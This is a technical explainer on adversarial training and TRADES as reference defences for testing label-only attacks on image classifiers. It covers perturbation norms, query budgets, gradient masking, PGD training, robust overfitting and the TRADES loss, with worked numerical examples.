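# Adversarial training and TRADES as baseline defences in evaluating decision-based attacks on image classifiers

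## What a label-only attack measures and why it needs reference defences

Adversarial training and TRADES train image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate changes to their input. Researchers use models trained with these methods as reference defences when they test decision-based attacks. In such an attack, the attacker alters an image until the classifier mislabels it, using only the label returned for each image submitted.

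An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, and computes a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the list usually has about 150,000 numbers.

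An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. An adversarial example is an input changed just enough to cross the boundary and be misclassified, while a person still sees the same thing. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of the network VGG-19, which correctly recognises a tiger cat but labels it a bus after a slight change to the pixels. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, attributes this weakness to too much of the data lying close to the boundary.

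### Measuring the change

Two norms are commonly used to measure how much an attacker changes an image. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker changes them by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, which is 0.04.

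The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the same change can differ considerably. If the attacker changes all three pixels by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm stays at 0.04 but the ℓ2 norm rises to about 0.07. If the attacker changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.04, the ℓ2 norm is about 2.2. A distortion, meaning the size of the change made to an image, therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest distortion that a defender allows for in training or at which a tester counts an attack as successful. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compares attacks and defences on CIFAR-10 with ε set at 8/255 for the ℓ∞ norm (eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, or about 0.031) and at 1.0 for the ℓ2 norm. Such limits are meant to keep the change too small to alter what the picture shows. *On Evaluating Adversarial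 Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that they are a crude stand-in for real threats, but argues that a model which fails under this narrow definition will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient shows how to change all the pixels together to increase the loss fastest. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the class probabilities, but can estimate a gradient by changing the image slightly and recording how the probabilities move. In a decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the winning label. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks it, and hopes the result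 also works on the real target.

How often real services return only a label is less clear than papers on these attacks tend to suggest. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, say that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often reveal nothing else. However, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks that work without a model's internals, describe most real services as returning scores for a few top classes. When Brendel and colleagues attacked two models run by the company Clarifai, the service also returned confidence scores, but their attack did not use them. Label-only access is probably best treated as a minimum, since an attacker who also gets scores can ignore them.

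Each picture submitted for a label is one query, and the query budget is the number of queries an attacker may make per image. Providers limit the rate of requests and charge for them, and Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker may also want to avoid raising suspicion. Early decision-based attacks needed many queries. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million per image to converge when attacking ResNet-50, though it reached barely visible changes much sooner. DeepFool, a white-box method, needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes through the same network. Current papers often report results at 1,000 queries or fewer.

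Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack must make the model return a wrong label chosen in advance, which is generally harder.

### The attacker's problem

With these pieces in place, the task has a short statement, here in the form that Xu and colleagues use. Given a correctly classified picture x, find the picture x′ that solves:

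minimise ‖x′ − x‖ₚ subject to Φ(x′) = 1

The bars denote the chosen norm (p is 2 or ∞). Φ equals 1 if the attack succeeds, meaning the model returns a wrong label (untargeted) or the chosen label (targeted), and 0 otherwise. Each query reveals Φ at one point. This gives very little information, because a small step almost anywhere in the space leaves the label unchanged. Queries are informative only near the decision boundary, so many of these attacks start from a large change that already fools the model and then shrink it.

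Another version of the task fixes ε first, and the attack searches for a misclassified image within that distance of the original. Results from the first version can be converted to this one without running the attack again. If an attack finds changes of size 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 for five images, its attack success rate, the share of attacked images misclassified within both ε and the query budget, is 60% at ε = 0.031 and 80% at ε = 0.06.

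A label-only attack returns the smallest change it found that fools the network. The size of that change is an upper limit on the true distance to the decision boundary, and how close it comes to that distance depends on the attack and the query budget. Xu and colleagues ran an established attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against the undefended network Inception-v4. The mean ℓ2 distortion was 44.53 after 2,000 queries and 11.65 after 10,000. Anyone who stopped at 2,000 queries would have judged the same network nearly four times as hard to fool. The strongest attack in the same comparison, which also used two substitute models, got down to 3.05.

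### Why an undefended target says little

An undefended model, one trained in the ordinary way, is too easy a target for distinguishing good attacks from mediocre ones. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared eight attack variants on an undefended ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Given 5,000 queries, four variants succeeded on all 200 test images.

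Smaller query budgets do separate the attacks, but the differences may not carry over to a harder target. RayS searches by flipping the signs of blocks of pixel changes, and ADBA is a later refinement of it. At 1,000 queries on the undefended network, ADBA succeeded on 93.5% of images and RayS on 89.5%. Liu and colleagues also tested adversarially trained models at the same budget. ADBA succeeded on 45.0% of images and RayS on 44.5% on ImageNet, and the rates were 20.0% and 20.5% on CIFAR-10. Each of these gaps is one image out of 200, so ADBA's lead in success rate vanished, though it still needed fewer queries for its successful attacks (an average of 143 against 189 on ImageNet). The defended networks also had a different architecture, so adversarial training may not account for the whole drop in success.

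The evaluation still needs an undefended model to check that the attack works. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that never works, and they advise trying every new attack on models known to be weak. If an attack fails on those, its failure on a defended model is no evidence that the defence works.

A reference defence must have withstood serious attempts to break it, and in the late 2010s few defences had. In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set out the now standard form of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their method trains a model on the worst perturbation found for each image. The Boundary Attack followed in December. Two months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference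 and broke six completely and one partially. Adversarial training held up, with a robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) of 47% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, close to the figure originally reported.

TRADES, introduced in January 2019, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for how much predictions change when the input is perturbed by up to ε. It was the basis of the winning entry, out of about 2,000, in a public robustness contest in 2018. When Dong and colleagues tested 16 models later in 2019, adversarially trained ones were the most robust, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training and TRADES performed best under white-box attack. These results are the main reason for using both as baselines. Xu and colleagues, however, paired adversarial training with a newer defence, MIMIR.

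### Why a defence needs attacks without gradients

Researchers need good attacks to test defences, as well as good defences to test attacks. A defence can look robust merely because of gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients are useless to an attacker. White-box attacks follow gradients, so they fail against such a model even if its decision boundary is as close to the inputs as ever.

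Defensive distillation, the classic example, trains a second network on the outputs of a first, with both networks' scores divided by a constant called the temperature, and then removes the division at test time. This multiplies the scores by the temperature, which pushes the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1 and makes the gradient of the loss almost vanish. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. But multiplying every score by the same number does not change which is highest, so the labels and the decision boundary stay the same.

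Distillation should therefore not affect an attack that uses only labels. When Brendel and colleagues tested this, a simple gradient attack failed outright on their distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its median squared distortion per pixel was 0.0042 for the distilled network and 0.0036 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, distillation somewhat more than doubled the squared distortion, which is an increase of about half in length. This is some gain in robustness, but far less than results from gradient attacks had suggested.

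Carlini and colleagues advise anyone proposing a defence to test it against at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack. White-box attackers have all the information that label-only attackers have and more, so they should do better. If they do worse, the defence is probably masking gradients. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that a one-line correction to the code broke Sabre, a published defence whose evaluation had included neither kind of attack. That evaluation had also reported the accuracy of the adversarial-training baseline as 30%, when the true figure was above 90%.

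Label-only attacks can also miss weaknesses in a defence. Dong and colleagues found that defences which add random noise hold up well against them, apparently because the predicted label varies between queries and misleads the search. White-box attackers can average over the noise. Decision-based attacks are therefore a useful check on gradient-based ones but a poor replacement for them.

### A claim about the attack or a claim about the defence

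An attack run against a defended model can serve as evidence for two quite different conclusions.

One claim made for a label-only attack is that it is efficient, meaning that on a given model and within a given ε, it needs fewer queries than its rivals or finds smaller changes with the same number. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) makes a claim of this sort, reporting significantly fewer queries than earlier decision-based attacks and competitive results against several widely used defences. To support such a claim, a researcher must hold the model fixed, vary the attack, and give every attack the same access. Suya and colleagues overturned one published comparison by giving the losing baseline the substitute models that the newer attack had used.

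The other conclusion, that the defence is robust, is much harder to support. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but a defender claiming robustness must show, as Athalye and colleagues put it, that no attack can succeed. Since nobody can run every attack, the accepted substitute is a determined attempt to break the defence with attacks built for it, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) holds that no claim of improved robustness is convincing without one. An off-the-shelf decision-based attack stopped at 1,000 queries falls well short of that standard.

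Weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is, sometimes by a lot. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. An evaluator with only the second figure would have credited the network with 18 points of robustness it did not have. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' best ImageNet result on an adversarially trained model was 50.5% success within 1,000 queries. This proves that about half of the attacked images have an adversarial example within ε, but the others may also have one that the attack did not find in 1,000 queries.

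## How adversarial training produces the first baseline

Adversarial training is ordinary training with an attack built into it. Before each update to the network's weights, the attack changes the training images so as to make the network's errors as large as it can within a fixed limit, and the network then learns from the changed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single optimisation problem:

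min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's parameters. δ is a change added to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those whose norm is at most ε. L is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. E is the average over image-label pairs drawn from the data, in practice the training set.

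Without the inner maximum and the δ, the objective is that of ordinary training. The attacker solves the maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no allowed change could fool the network, however the attacker looked for it. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for a neural network, as *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) points out, so training uses an approximate search.

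### A case that can be solved by hand

For a linear classifier, the maximum loss is easy to find. Suppose a two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.2) has the correct label y = +1, and the classifier has weights w = (2, −1). The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the classifier outputs +1 whenever the score is positive. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is also 0.8. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.371.

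An attacker may now change each pixel by up to 0.1 (ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm). To lower the score, the attacker moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, so the first decreases and the second increases. The image becomes (0.4, 0.3), the margin falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474. No allowed change lowers the margin further, because each pixel affects the score separately and both have moved by the full 0.1. In general, the margin of a linear classifier falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

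Adversarial training computes the weight update at (0.4, 0.3) instead of (0.5, 0.2). With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are about (2.151, −0.887), and the margin under the worst change rises from 0.5 to 0.594. An ordinary update would have given weights of (2.155, −0.938) and raised that margin to 0.581. Most of the difference comes from the second weight, which the adversarial update moves further towards zero because the attacker had raised the second pixel. Changes to that pixel then reduce the margin less. The gain from one update is small, but a typical CIFAR-10 run makes about 78,000 updates.

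### One training step

In a deep network, the direction that raises the loss fastest changes as the image moves, so a single calculation no longer finds the worst change. Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. The method is called descent, even though it increases the loss, because it minimises the negative of the loss.

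A training step begins with a batch of images, typically 128. The algorithm adds a random change to each, drawn from inside the ε-ball, which is the set of all images within distance ε of the original. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. For the ℓ∞ norm the rule is:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

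The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel. The clip operation is the projection, which brings any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value back to that limit. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels, the step size is 2, and the random start has raised a pixel by 3. If the gradient for that pixel stays positive, its change grows from 3 to 5, 7 and then 9, which the projection cuts back to 8. In the ℓ2 version, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε whenever it is longer.

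After the last step, the algorithm computes the loss on the changed images and updates the weights. It treats δ as a constant and does not differentiate through the search that produced it. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, partly justifies this by showing that, at the true worst change, the ordinary weight gradient also gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. But the theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, whereas common network components have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

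All this makes training expensive. With ten PGD steps, each weight update needs eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

### Why a single gradient step is not enough

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one step, of size ε, in the direction of the gradient's sign. For the linear classifier above, it finds the worst-case perturbation exactly. For deep networks, it can fail completely as a training method. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images and 90.3% of unchanged ones, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%.

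If a network scores better under attack than without one, something has probably gone wrong. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) traces the problem to the training objective, which a network can satisfy either by becoming robust or by developing a loss that curves so sharply near the data that a single gradient no longer points to a damaging change. In the second case, the training itself has produced gradient masking, and the network remains vulnerable to simple attacks.

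Using more attack steps during training makes gradient masking less likely. Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven steps often masks gradients unless the trainer takes special care. They used ten steps and found that adding more brought no significant improvement.

To test how well PGD finds the worst change, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, often far apart, but the losses there were nearly the same and none was much higher. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

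### The original results and the usual settings

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8/255 and seven PGD steps of size 2/255. An undefended network of the same design classified 95.2% of unchanged test images correctly and 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 87.3% and raised the second to 45.8%. On MNIST, with a far larger ε of 0.3, the adversarially trained network reached 98.8% on unchanged images and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

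Later results have surpassed these numbers. By 2020, Gowal and colleagues had reached 65.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a much larger network and extra data. This accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe as the mainstream benchmark in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*.

Later work has mostly kept the original recipe with small changes. The settings below come from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), whose ImageNet runs continued the training of published models.

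| Images | Norm | ε | PGD steps in training | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 10 steps of 2/255 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 10 steps of 15/255 | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 5 steps of 0.9/255 | ResNet-50 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3 | 7 steps of 0.5 | ResNet-50 |

Wide ResNet-28-10 is an image classifier with 28 layers, each ten times the standard width, and about 36 million parameters. Training on CIFAR-10 usually runs for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150.

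The ImageNet ℓ2 radius in the last row of the table is uncertain, because Rice and colleagues give it as 76/255 in one place, 128/255 in another and 3 in a third. Only the value of 3 fits well with a step size of 0.5. Anyone who downloads an ℓ2 model should therefore check the radius in its configuration file, because a tenfold difference in ε produces a different baseline.

### What the choices change

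The norm matters most, since adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with ℓ∞ changes. In that norm, the median change needed to fool it was 0.34, against 0.08 for an undefended network. In the ℓ2 norm, the figures were 1.4 and 1.1, so the defended network lost most of its advantage. It did worse than the undefended network when the attacker changed as few pixels as possible, with a median of 4 pixels needed to fool it, against 9. A change that is small in ℓ2 or affects few pixels can still exceed the ℓ∞ limit used in training. Turning two black pixels white, for example, is a change of only 1.41 in ℓ2, but it changes each pixel by 1.0, more than three times that limit. An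 ℓ2 attack on an ℓ∞-trained baseline is a legitimate experiment, but it tests how far the defence carries over to a norm not used in training.

A larger training ε should give more robustness and less ordinary accuracy, but the effect is modest near the usual value. When Gowal and colleagues raised the training ε from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and kept the test ε at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81% and accuracy on unchanged images fell from 84.85% to 83.60%. That drop is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so it should not carry much weight. Testing beyond the training ε can matter far more. The accuracy of the original MNIST network fell steeply just past its training ε of 0.3. On ImageNet, the training ε of 4/255 is about 0.016, so a tester who kept the limit of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used on an undefended model would allow perturbations about three times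 as large as those used in training.

Adversarial training also needs larger networks than ordinary training does. A boundary that separates a set of points may still cut through the ε-balls around them, and avoiding the balls requires a more complicated boundary. The smallest MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they learned the task well from unchanged images. On CIFAR-10, widening the network tenfold raised accuracy on unchanged images from 79.4% to 87.3% and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%. Depth also helps. Gowal and colleagues compared two networks that took about equally long to train, and the deeper, narrower one had about one percentage point higher robust accuracy.

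Extra data makes a bigger difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a common remedy is to add 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a larger collection and let an ordinary classifier label them. With the same network and training method, this raised Gowal and colleagues' robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%, and their accuracy on unchanged images from 84.85% to 90.93%. In a separate comparison, going from 500,000 extra images to a million lowered robust accuracy slightly, probably because the added pictures had less to do with the ten classes. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also found that the loss in ordinary accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. At least part of that loss therefore seems to be an avoidable result of having too few images.

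Even training settings that few people would think to report can affect robust accuracy. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that a slightly different weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small, can lower it by more than 7 points. They also found that papers proposing improved defences differed widely in such basic settings, so some of the published improvements may come more from the settings than from the new methods.

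### Robust overfitting and when to stop

Training for longer than necessary usually does little harm in ordinary deep learning, but it can undo much of the benefit of adversarial training. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped, around epoch 100, and then declined to 48.6% by the end. The network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images over the same period, so they call the decline robust overfitting.

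The drop in robust accuracy is easy to miss because accuracy on unchanged test images rose slightly, from 86.1% when robust accuracy peaked to 86.6% at the end of training. Choosing a network by its accuracy on unchanged images would have favoured the final one, which is 8 points less robust. Robust accuracy fell after its peak in every data set and norm tested, though to different degrees. With ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, the drop was under 3 points. Further ℓ∞ training of a published ImageNet model raised its robust accuracy to 37.3%, but it then fell to an average of 14.5%, with large swings between epochs.

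The remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping. The trainer sets aside some training images, attacks them with PGD at regular intervals, and keeps the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on them. With 1,000 images set aside, a smaller network trained by Rice and colleagues reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing the best version using the test set itself, which would be cheating, gave 53.3%. They also tried gentler learning-rate schedules, stronger penalties on the weights and two methods of altering the training images, but none of these on its own improved significantly on early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping clearly did, at 59.8%. They could not fully explain why robust overfitting happens.

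Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses it as the finished network, which makes the exact stopping point matter less. Gowal and colleagues found that the averaged network stayed near its best for about 25 epochs and was also 1.4 points more robust.

The term "adversarial training" is not enough to identify a baseline when comparing attacks. Stopping time made a difference of about 8 points in one experiment, and extra data made a difference of nearly 8 in another. An attack could easily look stronger than a rival from another paper just because the model it targeted had been trained for too long.

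### What the inner search can miss

Adversarial training is meant to minimise the highest loss over all allowed changes to an image, but PGD finds only one change, whose loss may be below that maximum. Training therefore reduces a lower bound on the maximum loss, which does not guarantee that the maximum itself falls. In the extreme case of the FGSM-trained network, the loss was small at the changes found during training, but PGD could still fool the network on every test image.

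PGD training leaves a smaller gap between accuracy against the training attack and accuracy against stronger attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 50.0% accuracy against the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% against 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% under a single 40-step run to 89.3% when the attacker could take 100 steps and restart 20 times. The method does not establish how much further a better search could lower accuracy.

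*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) explains that certified defences compute an upper bound on the worst loss. If the bound is low enough, no change within ε can fool the network. The two-pixel classifier already has such a certificate, because its margin falls by exactly three times ε, so its answer for that image is safe up to ε = 0.8/3, or about 0.27. For deep networks the bounds are looser, and in 2020 the accuracy that certified defences could guarantee was still below what adversarial training achieved in tests. Even a perfect inner search during training would establish robustness only on the training images, and robust overfitting shows that robustness can be much worse on test images.

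Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, but the original MNIST network has lost little accuracy to later attacks within the norm and ε used in training. When Schott and colleagues combined nine ℓ∞ attacks, it kept 88% accuracy at ε = 0.3, close to the 89.3% first reported. The nine included attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs and attacks that transfer changes from another network.

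Mądry and colleagues had reported, based on PGD, that the network also withstood large ℓ2 changes. When Schott and colleagues ran the ℓ2 version of PGD, the median change needed to fool the network was 4.8, but with the label-only Boundary Attack it was 1.4. On an undefended network, the figures were 1.1 and 1.2 respectively. Training had therefore made the network more than four times as hard to fool in ℓ2 as measured by PGD, but only about a sixth harder as measured by the Boundary Attack. The gap probably arose because training had left only three working filters out of 32 in the network's first layer, each of which ignores pixel values below a threshold. Small changes below the threshold don't affect the output, so the gradient there is zero and PGD can't use it to find an attack, although a larger change to the same pixel may still flip the label.

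## How TRADES trades accuracy against robustness

Adversarial training computes its loss only on attacked images, so the trainer cannot directly control how much accuracy the network loses on unmodified images. TRADES provides that control through β, the weight on its penalty for predictions that change when an image is attacked.

### Splitting the robust error

Robust error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong after the worst change within ε, or 100% minus robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues split it into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Every image that counts towards robust error belongs to exactly one of these groups, so:

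robust error = natural error + boundary error

Ten imaginary test images show how this works. Distances are in brightness levels, and ε is 8 levels.

| Images | Label without attack | Distance to decision boundary | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | wrong | not needed | natural error |
| 3, 4 and 5 | correct | 3, 5 and 7 | boundary error |
| 6 to 10 | correct | 9, 12, 15, 20 and 31 | neither |

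Natural error is 20%, boundary error is 30% and robust error is 50%. If ε rises to 10 levels, image 6 joins the boundary group and robust error rises to 60%, while natural error stays at 20%. At ε = 8, an attack that starts only from correctly classified images can succeed on at most three of the eight, or 37.5%.

Suppose a second classifier mislabels three of the ten images without attack, but only one of the other seven lies within ε of its decision boundary. Its robust error is 40%, lower than the first classifier's, but its ordinary accuracy is 70% rather than 80%. TRADES is a way of choosing between such classifiers.

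### From error counts to a loss

Gradient methods cannot minimise these errors directly. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. TRADES replaces each count with a surrogate loss, a function that has useful gradients and never falls below the count.

Zhang and colleagues derive the method for two classes, with labels y = +1 and −1 and a score f(x) whose sign gives the predicted label. The classifier misclassifies an image when f(x)·y is negative. An image lies near the decision boundary when some allowed image x′ has a score of the opposite sign, which makes f(x)·f(x′) negative. The surrogate φ(z) = log₂(1 + e^(−z)) equals 1 at zero and grows as z becomes more negative, so φ(f(x)·y) is at least 1 for every misclassified image. Likewise, the maximum of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) over all allowed x′ is at least 1 for every image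 near the boundary. Dividing by a positive number λ doesn't change the sign, so λ can be tuned.

The correct label y does not appear in the boundary term because the derivation counts every image near the boundary, including those the classifier already gets wrong. This overstates the boundary error somewhat, but it lets a trainer apply the term to unlabelled images.

For networks with many classes, the training objective becomes:

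min over θ of E [ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network computes for x, and x′ ranges over images within ε of x. CE is the cross-entropy on the unchanged image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It sums p·log(p/q) over the classes, where p is the probability on the unchanged image and q the probability on the changed one, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. The weight β equals 1/λ, so 1/λ = 6 in one paper and β = 6 in another are the same setting.

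### The bound and its limits

The theory behind TRADES is an upper bound on robust error:

R_rob − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(S − S*) + E [ max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

R_rob is the classifier's robust error, and R* is the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach on the task. S is the average surrogate loss on unchanged images, and S* is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ gives the largest excess natural error possible for a given excess surrogate loss, S − S*. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), ψ⁻¹ returns its input unchanged.

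The bound follows from limiting each part of the split separately. A classical result limits the excess natural error to ψ⁻¹(S − S*), and the surrogate φ gives an upper bound on the boundary error, as described above.

The theorem holds for any data distribution and any positive λ, but only for two classes. The surrogate loss φ must be non-negative, with φ(0) at least 1. It must also be classification-calibrated, meaning that whenever one label is more likely than the other, a score favouring the less likely label has a strictly higher expected loss. The logistic loss in the linear example above satisfies φ(0) ≥ 1 only if the logarithm has base 2, since the natural logarithm makes φ(0) about 0.693.

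Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight in the worst case. For surrogates that approach zero at large positive scores, they construct a data distribution and a classifier that come arbitrarily close to the bound. No tighter bound of the same form can therefore hold for all data, but this one may still be loose for photographs.

The TRADES paper tests its bound on real images, but the result is less convincing than the paper suggests. For a network trained to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of the inequality differed by only 0.006 to 0.007. But the robust error was also about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was meant to approximate.

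The objective used in training differs from the theorem. It leaves out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity, moves λ from inside the surrogate to a weight outside it, and uses a multi-class loss. Training also averages over a finite dataset and only approximates the maximum. The theorem therefore explains why the loss has two terms, but it does not provide a guarantee for any trained network.

### One training step

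A TRADES step resembles a step of adversarial training, with a different target for the attack. For each image in the batch, the algorithm:

1. Adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level.
2. Takes a PGD step that increases the KL divergence between the predictions on the original and the changed image.
3. Repeats this, usually ten times.
4. Computes the cross-entropy on the original image, adds β times the divergence, and updates the weights using the gradient of the sum.

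The noise is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so the gradient there is also zero and the search would never start.

TRADES's search moves away from the model's own prediction, whereas adversarial training's search moves away from the true label. The two-pixel linear classifier makes the difference concrete. Its margin was 0.8 on the unchanged image, which corresponds to a probability of 0.690 for the correct class. The worst change lowered the margin to 0.5 and the probability to 0.622. The divergence is:

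0.690 · ln(0.690/0.622) + 0.310 · ln(0.310/0.378) ≈ 0.010

Raising the margin to 1.1 instead gives only 0.009, so the TRADES search picks the same change as adversarial training. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.371 + 6 × 0.010, or about 0.431, compared with 0.474 for adversarial training. The two formulas measure different things, so the lower loss does not mean that TRADES is less strict.

With a learning rate of 1, the TRADES update gives weights of about (2.125, −0.893) and raises the worst-case margin to 0.582, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.594. The attacker can reduce the margin by 0.302 after the TRADES update and by 0.304 after the adversarial one. The TRADES update does slightly more to make the prediction steady and less to make it correct.

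The two searches can move the score in opposite directions. Suppose the correct label of the same image were −1, so that the classifier is wrong. Adversarial training would raise the score from 0.8 to 1.1, making the error worse. The TRADES search does not use the label, so it would still lower the score to 0.5, closer to the correct label. The penalty then discourages the classifier from changing its prediction, and only the cross-entropy term pushes it towards the correct label.

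### What β does

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, at ε = 0.031, and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. Six of the ten show the pattern:

| β | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of ordinary accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of ordinary accuracy, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points and loses 1.2. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, ordinary accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β, probably because the task is so easy.

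How much accuracy TRADES loses for a given gain in robustness depends on the rest of the training recipe. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 with β at 1, 3 and 6. Robust accuracy rose from 43.7% to 46.6% and then 48.6%, while ordinary accuracy barely changed (85.0%, 85.6% and 84.5%).

For their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network, Wide ResNet-34-10, for 100 epochs. The results below are for a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031. The error columns come from applying the split to the published accuracies.

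| Model | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
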